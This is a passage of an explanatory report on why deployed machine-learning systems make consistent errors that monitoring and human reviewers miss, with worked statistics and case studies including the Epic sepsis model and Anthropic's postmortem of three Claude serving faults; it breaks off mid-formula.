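Underspecification means that retraining a model can introduce new consistent errors without changing its test score. It also means that removing a shortcut doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, because an equally accurate model without the shortcut may exist. To find that model, developers need to test models on data beyond the usual test set, such as images from an unfamiliar camera.

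### A different population or different equipment

A model can also start to make more errors without changing, because the cases it is used on come to differ from the cases it was trained on. Researchers call such a difference "distribution shift". Suppose the small group from the earlier calculation grows from 2% to 20% of cases, while the model's accuracy on each group stays the same. Overall accuracy then falls from 96.3% to 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 60% = 89.6%.

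This can happen when a hospital uses a model in a new department. Most of the pneumothorax images in the test set came from patients with drains, but an emergency department sees many patients before anyone has treated them. The AUC of 0.77 would be a better guide to the model's performance there than the overall figure of 0.87. Similarly, if an insurer's model treats two addresses as a sign of fraud, it will make many more false accusations when many more people move house.

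New equipment changes a model's inputs even if the patients stay the same. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports on PathoROB, a test of 20 pathology foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to specific tasks, such as recognising a type of tumour. The test used 99,392 small tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models represented images from the same centre as more alike than images of the same biological type. When the researchers deliberately linked centres with particular labels, greater access to technical cues about the centre was associated with more errors.

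A hospital that adopts such a model or replaces its scanner could therefore get different results for the same disease. But neither PathoROB nor the eye-disease experiment followed a hospital through such a change, so they don't show how often results differ or how much harm this does.

Making a model ignore differences between hospitals is not a safe general remedy. According to the same paper, this can remove a real shortcut, suppress medically relevant differences, or both. For instance, a specialist centre may see a form of a disease that is rare elsewhere, and a model that ignores the centre could lose useful information.

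### Wrong with high confidence

Many organisations try to limit errors by having a person check the cases where a model's confidence scores are lowest. This works for errors with low scores, but consistent errors often have higher scores.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a model that distinguishes cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training photographs are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the model may learn to use colour alone and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The confidence score comes from the same rule as the label, so it gives no warning that the rule is wrong.

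Researchers call such errors "unknown unknowns" and call errors that a model makes with low confidence "known unknowns". The names refer to the model's confidence score, not to what people know. If staff have noticed that the model always mistakes white dogs for cats, the error is a known failure in the sense used for the insurer's windscreen claims, but still an unknown unknown.

The effect on human review can be large. In 10,000 cases from the same two groups as before, the model makes 294 errors on the 9,800 cases in the large group and 80 on the 200 in the small one. If a person reviews only the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence, and these include 200 of the large group's errors but none of the small group's, the review misses all 80 errors in the small group.

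| | Errors before review | Errors after review | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (9,800 cases) | 294 | 94 | 99.0% |
| Small group (200 cases) | 80 | 80 | 60.0% |
| All cases (10,000) | 374 | 174 | 98.3% |

Even if the reviewer corrects every error in those 1,000 cases, the small group gains nothing. Overall accuracy rises from 96.3% to 98.3%, which makes the system look safer, but the small group now accounts for almost half of the remaining errors. The review is still worthwhile because it removes 200 errors, but the manager can't conclude from a good catch rate among reviewed cases that the other 9,000 are fine.

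Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested ways of finding confident errors. They trained a model on photographs of black dogs and of cats that were not black, then looked at the photographs it labelled "cat" with a confidence above 0.65. They could check a fifth of these. Sorting the photographs into groups of similar images and returning more often to groups where errors had turned up worked better than checking the least confident ones first. The researchers had created the gap in the training data, which probably made the errors easier to find. Their method also relies on errors being clustered, and it does no better than a random search if the available features cannot distinguish the clusters.

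### Searching for the groups a model gets wrong

Later researchers have built on the idea that consistent errors cluster. Their methods, known as slice discovery or subgroup discovery, automatically sort cases into groups and look for those with unusually high error rates. This can reveal problems that a comparison by age, sex or ethnicity would miss.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues looked for groups of chest X-rays and skin lesion photographs on which a classifier was less accurate. A separate image model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and an algorithm grouped pictures with similar numbers and similar predictions. For the X-rays, the classifier was right about 90% of the time in most groups but less than 60% of the time in some. No group based on the 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses,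 had accuracy that low. The low-accuracy groups did not match patients' demographics well, so a hospital that compared accuracy only across demographic groups would probably have missed them.

The most extreme result was a group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which the classifier was 5% accurate. It must have classified nearly all the benign lesions in the group as malignant. When a disease is very rare, most positive results are false, as with the insurer's fraud flags. The algorithm grouped lesions partly by the classifier's predictions, so it may have collected many of these false positives in this group. But the groups matched visible features such as colour and size quite well, which suggests that the lesions in each group had more in common than a wrong prediction.

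Researchers can test the methods more directly by planting a fault and seeing whether the search finds it. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) did this with chest X-rays, using different combinations of the images, the radiologists' reports and technical data about each image. They planted a shortcut based on medical devices, made side-view images of an enlarged heart rare, and mislabelled some front-view images. The table shows what share of the top ten images in a discovered group belonged to the affected group. For comparison, the second column gives that group's share of all misclassified images, without any search.

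| Planted fault | No search | Search using images only | Best combination of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Rare group | 30% | 62% | 91% |
| Wrong labels | 67% | 67% | 74% |

The search worked best for the rare group, but the technical data recorded the view directly, so the answer was already in the data. For wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations did better than no search. With technical data alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid group.

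Real audits would probably be harder. Liu and colleagues let the algorithm propose up to five groups and reported the one that best matched the planted fault, but an auditor doesn't know which group to choose. The affected images also made up 20% of each 300-image test set, or 60 images, whereas at 2% there would have been only six.

Someone also has to work out what the images in a group have in common. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer-science students groups of photographs that an object-detection model had trouble with. The students described each group, and the researchers checked the descriptions on other photographs. When one method was used to form the groups, 73% of the descriptions identified a type of image on which the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower. The figure was 49% for a second method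 and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the first method was significantly better than random.

Methods for discovering a model's errors select for failures, so they may show ten failures on broccoli pizza when the model handles most broccoli pizzas well. The three people who saw the same group of errors all agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases, and groups that looked coherent were no more likely than others to lead to a correct description. A developer who acts on the first plausible description could therefore spend months collecting data for a kind of input the model already handles well.

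Newer methods try to explain the groups automatically, often with a separate language model. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that such explanations are not directly connected to how the classifier reached its answer. They instead use classifiers that first predict concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base the final answer on those. The researchers can change one concept at a time and see which change affects the answer. This gives a more direct explanation, but it works only for classifiers built this way. Some of the groups it finds reflect scattered errors with no common cause, so the method ranks the groups by coherence.

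It is hard to know how well these methods would work on unfamiliar faults. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that the standard tests mostly involve simplified shortcuts in image classification. One popular test, for example, uses pictures of land and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Finding such a planted pattern is useful evidence that a method works, but little evidence of how well it would find errors that nobody has thought of.

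### Fluent but false text

Language models make a different kind of error. Developers first train them on a very large body of text to predict each word, or part of a word, from those before it. The model learns which continuations are likely, but a likely continuation can be false. Further training can make false statements less common, though the model still produces its answer by predicting one piece at a time.

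A hypothetical tool turns recorded medical appointments into written notes. Many of the notes it learned from contain the line "no known allergies". If a doctor forgets to ask about allergies, the tool may add the line anyway, because notes of that type usually have it. If it does this whenever the subject doesn't come up, the error is consistent and affects the patients whose doctors forgot to ask. Someone who might have checked because the line was missing now has a reason not to.

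A long text also contains many statements that could be wrong. Suppose a note contains 30 statements, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole note is correct is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one note in four contains at least one false statement. A reviewer has to check all 30 statements to be sure of finding it, whereas a classifier gives only a single category to check. If errors tend to occur together, fewer notes have any, but those notes have more errors on average.

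The 2026 studies by Wu and by Chanda and colleagues show that such text can mislead people, but not how often it does. Wu counted failures without measuring the share of outputs that were wrong. Chanda and colleagues counted the right answers that physicians changed to wrong ones, which leaves out any bad advice the physicians ignored.

Some false statements are easier to catch because they change when the model is asked again. If a model invents a court case, asking again may produce a different one, which is a warning that the case may not be real. Repeating the question is less useful for a false statement like "no known allergies", which the model may well give every time because the phrase is so common in real medical notes.

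## Why monitoring can miss a consistent error

Monitoring means collecting data from a running system to check whether it still works as intended. This is fairly easy for an ordinary web service because software can record whether each request succeeded and how long it took. Checking a classifier's answer also requires the correct answer, which has to come from outside the system.

Suppose a lender's model scores a loan application, and the lender's software compares the score with a threshold and approves a one-year loan. The engineers know within a minute that the request succeeded, but it will take them about a year to learn whether the borrower repays. If the software had rejected the application, they would never learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

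### What service metrics record

Engineers routinely measure uptime, response time, error codes and server load. All of these would look normal even if a bug gave each applicant the score of the next person in the queue.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly from banking, financial technology and e-commerce. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Another described mistakes in the rules that turn scores into actions. The software accepts a mistaken change to these rules as valid and runs normally, but takes the wrong action.

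In six of the seven sessions, teams also tracked the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it classified as positive. One team expected about 5% and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. This check catches large faults but can miss a consistent error that affects a small group. Suppose a fraud model that normally flags 5% of claims starts wrongly flagging an extra quarter of the people who have just moved house. If they make up 2% of all claimants, the overall share rises to 5.5%, within the 4–6% range that Leest and colleagues give as an example of an alert rule. Teams in only three sessions described tracking accuracy itself, which they could do only when they had feedback on the outcomes.

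### Answers that arrive late

Label delay, the wait for ground truth, limits how quickly a team can measure a rise in errors. If a fault enters the lender's model in January, the lender won't have complete results for that month's loans until the following January, after the model has made decisions for another year.

Labels that arrive early can also mislead. A borrower who stops paying in March has a label in March, while one who will repay in full has none until the loan ends. If the lender looked after six months at only the loans with labels, it would see mostly defaults. It can avoid this by comparing new loans with older ones at the same age, but that reveals only problems that show up early.

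In some settings, the correct answer never becomes known. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists missing ground truth as a barrier to checking whether a system still works, and notes that evaluators often have no reliable reference for judging a language model's answer. The US standards agency NIST published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, and it draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

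### Outcomes that a decision hides

Decisions also determine which outcomes anyone sees. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of them default. The model was correct for 95% of the people it approved, but nobody knows whether the 200 it rejected would have repaid. If all of them would have defaulted, the model was right 960 times out of 1,000, and if all of them would have repaid, it was right only 760 times. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, and waiting longer will not narrow the range.

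A lender sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If the model wrongly approves a group of people, their defaults appear in the records and the lender can correct the mistake. But if it wrongly rejects everyone who has just moved house, the records can't show that any of them would have repaid, so retraining the model on those records can't fix the error.

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a hospital acts on a model's correct warning that a patient is likely to be readmitted, it may prevent the readmission, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

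One way around the problem is to not act on the model's predictions for a small random share of cases. A financial-technology team told Leest and colleagues that it does this for some of its traffic. The lender could approve 20 of the 200 rejected applicants at random and see how many repay. But it would lose money on applicants the model was right to reject, and in other settings ignoring the model can be dangerous or illegal. Teams in two of the sessions said that regulation or business risk prevented them from withholding the model's intervention.

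### Checking the inputs instead

When labels are late or missing, teams often check whether the inputs have changed. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. In symbols, with x for the inputs and y for the correct answer:

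P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), how common each kind of case is. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), how likely each answer is for a given kind of case. Only data drift can be measured without labels.

A drift test compares recent inputs with those from a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, does this for a single number, such as the claim amount. For every possible amount, it compares the share of claims below that amount in the two periods, and it raises an alarm if the largest gap is too big to be chance. At the usual 5% level, a gap of about 1.9 percentage points is enough with 10,000 claims in each period, but 0.2 points is enough with a million, so a large company will get alarms about changes that hardly matter.

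The test is an unreliable stand-in for accuracy because a model's inputs can change without making it less accurate, and its accuracy can fall while its inputs stay the same. Inflation, for example, can raise every claim amount without making fraud harder to recognise, in which case the alarm is harmless. But if a repair shop that used to fit new windscreens starts fitting used ones and billing for new ones, its claims become fraudulent. The number of claims, the amounts and the dates all stay the same, so no test on those inputs will detect the change.

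A drift test can also miss an error that was there from the start. If the care-management algorithm's inputs had never changed, a drift test would have found nothing, because the reference period contained the same bias against Black patients.

Teams in two of the focus groups also complained of many false positives. One team had reduced them by acting only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values along with a shift in predictions. That seems sensible for finding broken data feeds, but it doesn't help detect a consistent error like the one with the windscreens.

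### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate the accuracy itself. The simplest averages the model's confidence scores. A model is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its expected accuracy. If it gives 98% confidence to 600 cases and 85% to another 400, the estimate is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 85% = 92.8%.

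The estimate is only as accurate as the model's calibration on the new cases. If a model confidently labels white dogs as cats, each of those errors raises the estimate. Good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee good calibration on new data, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested eye-disease models on images from an unfamiliar camera.

Another method reweights the accuracy measured on each group in old, labelled data to match the current mix of cases. The earlier calculation in which a difficult group grew from 2% to 20% of cases used this method. The method assumes that the model is still as accurate within each group as it used to be, and that the old data include every kind of case that now turns up. It can't estimate accuracy on cases from a new type of camera, and it would miss the windscreen fraud, because that fraud makes the model less accurate within a group whose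 size hasn't changed.

A third approach estimates how common the condition has become. The insurer's classifier flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. If b is the share of claims that are fraudulent, then:

share flagged = 0.80 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

At a base rate of 2%, the classifier flags 6.5% of claims. If that rises to 9.5%, solving the equation gives a base rate of 6%. The insurer would conclude that fraud had tripled and that about half of its flags were now correct (48 of 95 in every 1,000 claims). This assumes that fraudulent and honest claims still look the way they did. If the extra flags instead fall on honest customers who have moved house, fraud could still be at 2%, with only 16 of the 95 flags correct, and the insurer would be mistaking the extra false flags for fraud.

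Any method of monitoring without labels has to make some assumption of this kind. If two situations produce the same inputs, the model gives them the same scores, and any calculation based only on inputs and scores gives the same result for both. In Bajaj's terms, monitoring without labels is structurally blind to the windscreen fraud. The assumptions may be reasonable in a particular case, and an estimate that is right most of the time is useful, but checking the estimate requires at least some labelled cases.

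### How many labelled cases it takes

A team that can get labels still needs enough of them to tell a real rise in errors from bad luck. Suppose the error rate has been 2% and the team wants to know if it has risen to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The standard approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

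Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ is the new one. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. A one-sided test looks only for a rise. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.03, n is about 1,400. The team would expect 28 errors in 1,400 cases at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at about 37 errors.

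The number grows quickly if the rise affects only a small group. The last column of the table assumes the team can label 200 cases a month.

| Where the error rate rises from 2% to 3% | What the team checks | Labelled cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | Overall error rate | 1,400 | 7 months |
| A group with 2% of cases | That group's error rate, within a simple random sample | 70,000 | 29 years |
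| A group with 2% of cases | Overall error rate | About 3 million | Over 1,200 years |

The random sample in the second row has to be 70,000 because only 2% of it, or 1,400 cases, will come from the group. In the third row, the overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.02%. An audit that samples directly from the group would need just 1,400 cases, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem in that group.

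These figures are for a small rise. The fault in the earlier example, which raised the error rate for recent movers by 25 percentage points, is much easier to find. If their error rate goes from 5% to 30%, about 14 labelled movers are enough to detect the change, and a random sample of 700 cases will contain that many on average. A team that watched only the overall rate, which rises from 5% to 5.5%, would need about 12,000 labelled cases. Breaking results down by group therefore helps a great deal, although a team that tests 100 groups at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing is wrong.

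The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the old error rate is known exactly and that every label is correct. If the team has to estimate both rates from samples, it needs about 3,000 cases from each period instead of 1,400 from one.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

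That year a University of Michigan team, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published what it described as the first independent validation. Across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, the model had an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Of the patients it correctly identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

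The difference from Epic's figures came largely from the labels. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the model could do well on Epic's test partly by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, much as the skin-cancer model relied on surgical ink. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one, though he did not call its analysis wrong. A hospital that monitored the model using Epic's definition would probably have kept getting reassuring results.

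Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company also argued the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This second argument has some merit, since finding those patients earlier could have saved lives, though staff would have had to assess about 38 patients for each one. The threshold argument is weaker because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

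Later studies found that the model's performance varied a lot. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes differences between nine hospitals in more than 800,000 patient encounters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports an average of 0.65 from a meta-analysis. Epic responded that most of the studies covered its older models.

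The company released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It did better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Even so, when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or raise many more alarms than it expected.

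As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original despite its well-known weaknesses. Some of these may have found in local tests that it worked for them, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them.

Measuring the new version's accuracy is also difficult. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which helps get the patient counted as a sepsis case and the alert counted as correct. If a patient had sepsis but nobody treated it, the system's failure to flag it doesn't count as a miss. The researchers think the effect of the alerts was small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and all four sites had already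 been using alerts from the old version.

One way to avoid this influence is to run a model without showing anyone its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis was used. The number of patients with sepsis was 2,366 under one definition and 5,832 under another. The AUC under the most inclusive definition stayed at 0.89 when scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics were left out. It fell to 0.75 when scores from after the first lactate test, another sign that a clinician suspects sepsis, were left out.

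### Three faults in Claude

Language models are harder to monitor in some ways, because most requests have no single right answer. In August and early September 2025, three faults caused Anthropic's Claude models to give some users worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes the faults in unusual detail. All three were in the software and servers that run the models, not in what the models had learned.

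| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | September 4 | Worse answers, with no single obvious symptom |
| A wrong setting on some servers | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A compiler bug that new code exposed | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | The system sometimes dropped the most likely next word |

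The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the problem much worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. The September 4 fix took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms, and it had not fully reached Amazon's when Anthropic published its account.

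An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after finding that the system occasionally dropped the most likely word. In August they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the deeper bug, which came and went depending on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the first reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the deterioration looked random, with no single cause.

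The sample-size formula helps explain why ordinary tests missed the misrouting. Suppose a test that Claude normally fails 10% of the time runs on the live system, and 0.8% of its questions go to the wrong server. Even if Claude failed all of those, its failure rate would rise only to about 10.7%, and detecting that increase would take about 11,000 questions. If misrouting spoiled only a quarter of the answers that would otherwise have been right, it would take about 170,000. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers could not detect the fault with any number of questions.

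Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests, run them continuously on the live system and build better tools for investigating complaints. It also asked users to keep sending reports.

### What organisations monitor

Published monitoring methods mostly cover what is easy to measure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers and the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Operational measures such as speed and cost were among the most commonly monitored, along with changes in inputs and predictions. Only two sources discussed monitoring concept drift. None covered the whole system, from the incoming data to the effects on the business.

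There is also little evidence about how well the methods work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported tests on a live system. Most of the 45 were not academic papers, and many were vendors' product pages, which rarely contain experiments. Some of these tools may work well, but a hospital or insurer would have little evidence for choosing between them.

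Experts at NIST's workshops also described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and said it was often unclear what to measure or what to do when something looked wrong. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often monitoring fails. But the complaints match those from the focus groups, where teams could easily see that data had changed and struggled to tell whether the change mattered.

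Many of those teams relied on people to notice wrong outputs. In five of the seven focus groups, knowledge of what a correct output looks like was held largely by analysts and product staff, who reported when something seemed wrong. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner told Leest and colleagues. This can catch errors that no automatic check covers, as long as the colleagues keep checking the outputs.

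## How reliable automation reduces human checking

People tend to check a system's outputs less, or less well, the longer the system seems to work. This is partly because human attention is limited, but a reviewer who rarely finds errors may also have sensible reasons to spend the time on something else.

### Attention on a long watch

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their task in a laboratory, using a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report the jump. Shalev writes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that there were 12 jumps every 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements, and that sessions lasted up to two hours.

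After about half an hour, observers missed many more jumps, and they did not improve for the rest of the session. A 30-minute break restored their performance completely. In another version of the test, observers got a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. They could evidently still see the jumps, so tired eyes can't fully explain why they missed them.

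Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a long watch. Observers may get worse at telling a jump from a normal step, or they may start to need more evidence before reporting a jump, like a classifier whose threshold has been raised. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies that tried to separate these explanations. The first found support for both, and also for brief lapses of attention. Later studies confirmed only the lapses and the need for more evidence.

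Mackworth's task resembles watching a live display, as the officers on the *Royal Majesty* did. It is less like reviewing insurance claims, because a jump is over in a second, whereas a claim stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. Experiments on searching for rare objects are a better guide to work like claim review.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in crowded pictures, a task somewhat like screening airport baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

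Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with one change, letting half of the participants press a key to correct their previous answer. The twenty participants, all young adults, searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool, such as a hammer.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Missed, no chance to correct | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
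|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Many participants had noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent", because that was nearly always the right answer. This suggests that an "undo" button could prevent many misses in fast, repetitive work. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the finding applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and pointed to a 2003 study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on how well they detected it. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare, and describes the effect as stubborn.

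Boredom may explain much of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. It probably doesn't account for the whole effect, because people whose minds wandered took longer to answer "absent", while people searching for rare targets answered faster.

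People who check a model's work are searching for its errors, and these targets become rarer as the model improves. Suppose reviewers behave like Fleck and Mitroff's participants without the correction key, and an update cuts a model's error rate from 10% to 2%. In 10,000 cases, the reviewers would miss 190 of 1,000 errors before the update and 62 of 200 after it. Their catch rate would fall from 81% to 69%, but they would miss far fewer errors. The low-prevalence effect is therefore no reason to avoid improving a system, even though reviewers should be expected to catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

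The effect may be much stronger for rare kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 types of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who is good at catching a model's common mistakes could often miss one that affects only a few customers a week, even if the model gets those customers' cases wrong every time.

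### Steady performance and competing tasks

Reviewers also adjust to how a system has behaved so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

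For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than participants with the variable routine were.

The result depended on participants having other work to do. In a second experiment, monitoring was their only task, and they caught the routine's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Mackworth's findings, since his observers worked for up to two hours without a break.

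Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 explanation is that tasks compete for a person's attention. In their account, someone with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one to those that need constant input. If nothing bad seems to happen, the person learns that looking away is safe and does it more. Their review found this pattern in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

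A deployed classifier is usually much more like automation with constant reliability than automation whose reliability varies. The same model handles the same kind of case every day, and the person who approves its output often has calls to answer and other files to close. If an update then introduces a fault, the reviewer has had months to learn that it is safe not to check.

### Trust that grows from errors nobody noticed

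Even a reviewer who reasons perfectly from experience can come to trust a system too much, because that experience includes only the errors the reviewer noticed.

Suppose a reviewer knows nothing about a new system and treats every possible error rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After *n* cases in which the reviewer notices no error, the probability of that experience under an error rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all the possible rates, weighted by this probability, gives:

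estimated error rate = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if the reviewer had started with two imaginary cases, one right and one wrong, and then added the real ones. The estimate starts at 50% and falls to 10% after eight clean cases, 1% after 98, and 1/202, or about 0.5%, after 200.

A reviewer who notices no errors in 200 cases has probably missed about four if the system's true error rate is 2%. A reviewer who catches every error would have only about a 2% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of finding none in that many cases. A reviewer who catches 25% of errors would notice an average of one in 200 cases, and would have a 37% chance of noticing none. On average, that reviewer would put the error rate at about 0.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

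A reviewer who finds errors in 0.5% of cases, and knows that they catch only 25% of errors, can estimate the true error rate by dividing 0.5% by 0.25, which gives 2%. But measuring a catch rate requires ground truth for the cases the reviewer approved. Most reviewers never see any, so they can easily assume that an error would have been obvious.

The estimate gets worse if the reviewer also counts cases that nobody checked. Someone who checks 200 cases, approves another 800 without checking them and hears no complaints might feel that the system has been right 1,000 times in a row, which would suggest an error rate of 0.1%. The 800 unchecked cases are weak evidence at best, because many wrong decisions produce no complaint and any complaints may go to another department.

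People can place very different levels of trust in two systems with the same error rate if one system's errors are harder to notice. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw a model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it. When a system's mistakes look like normal output, users don't notice them, and they may come to trust that system more than a better one whose few mistakes are obvious.

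### When not checking makes sense

Checking takes time that a reviewer could spend on other work. A simple model of the choice is that it pays to check a case only if:

p × d × L > c

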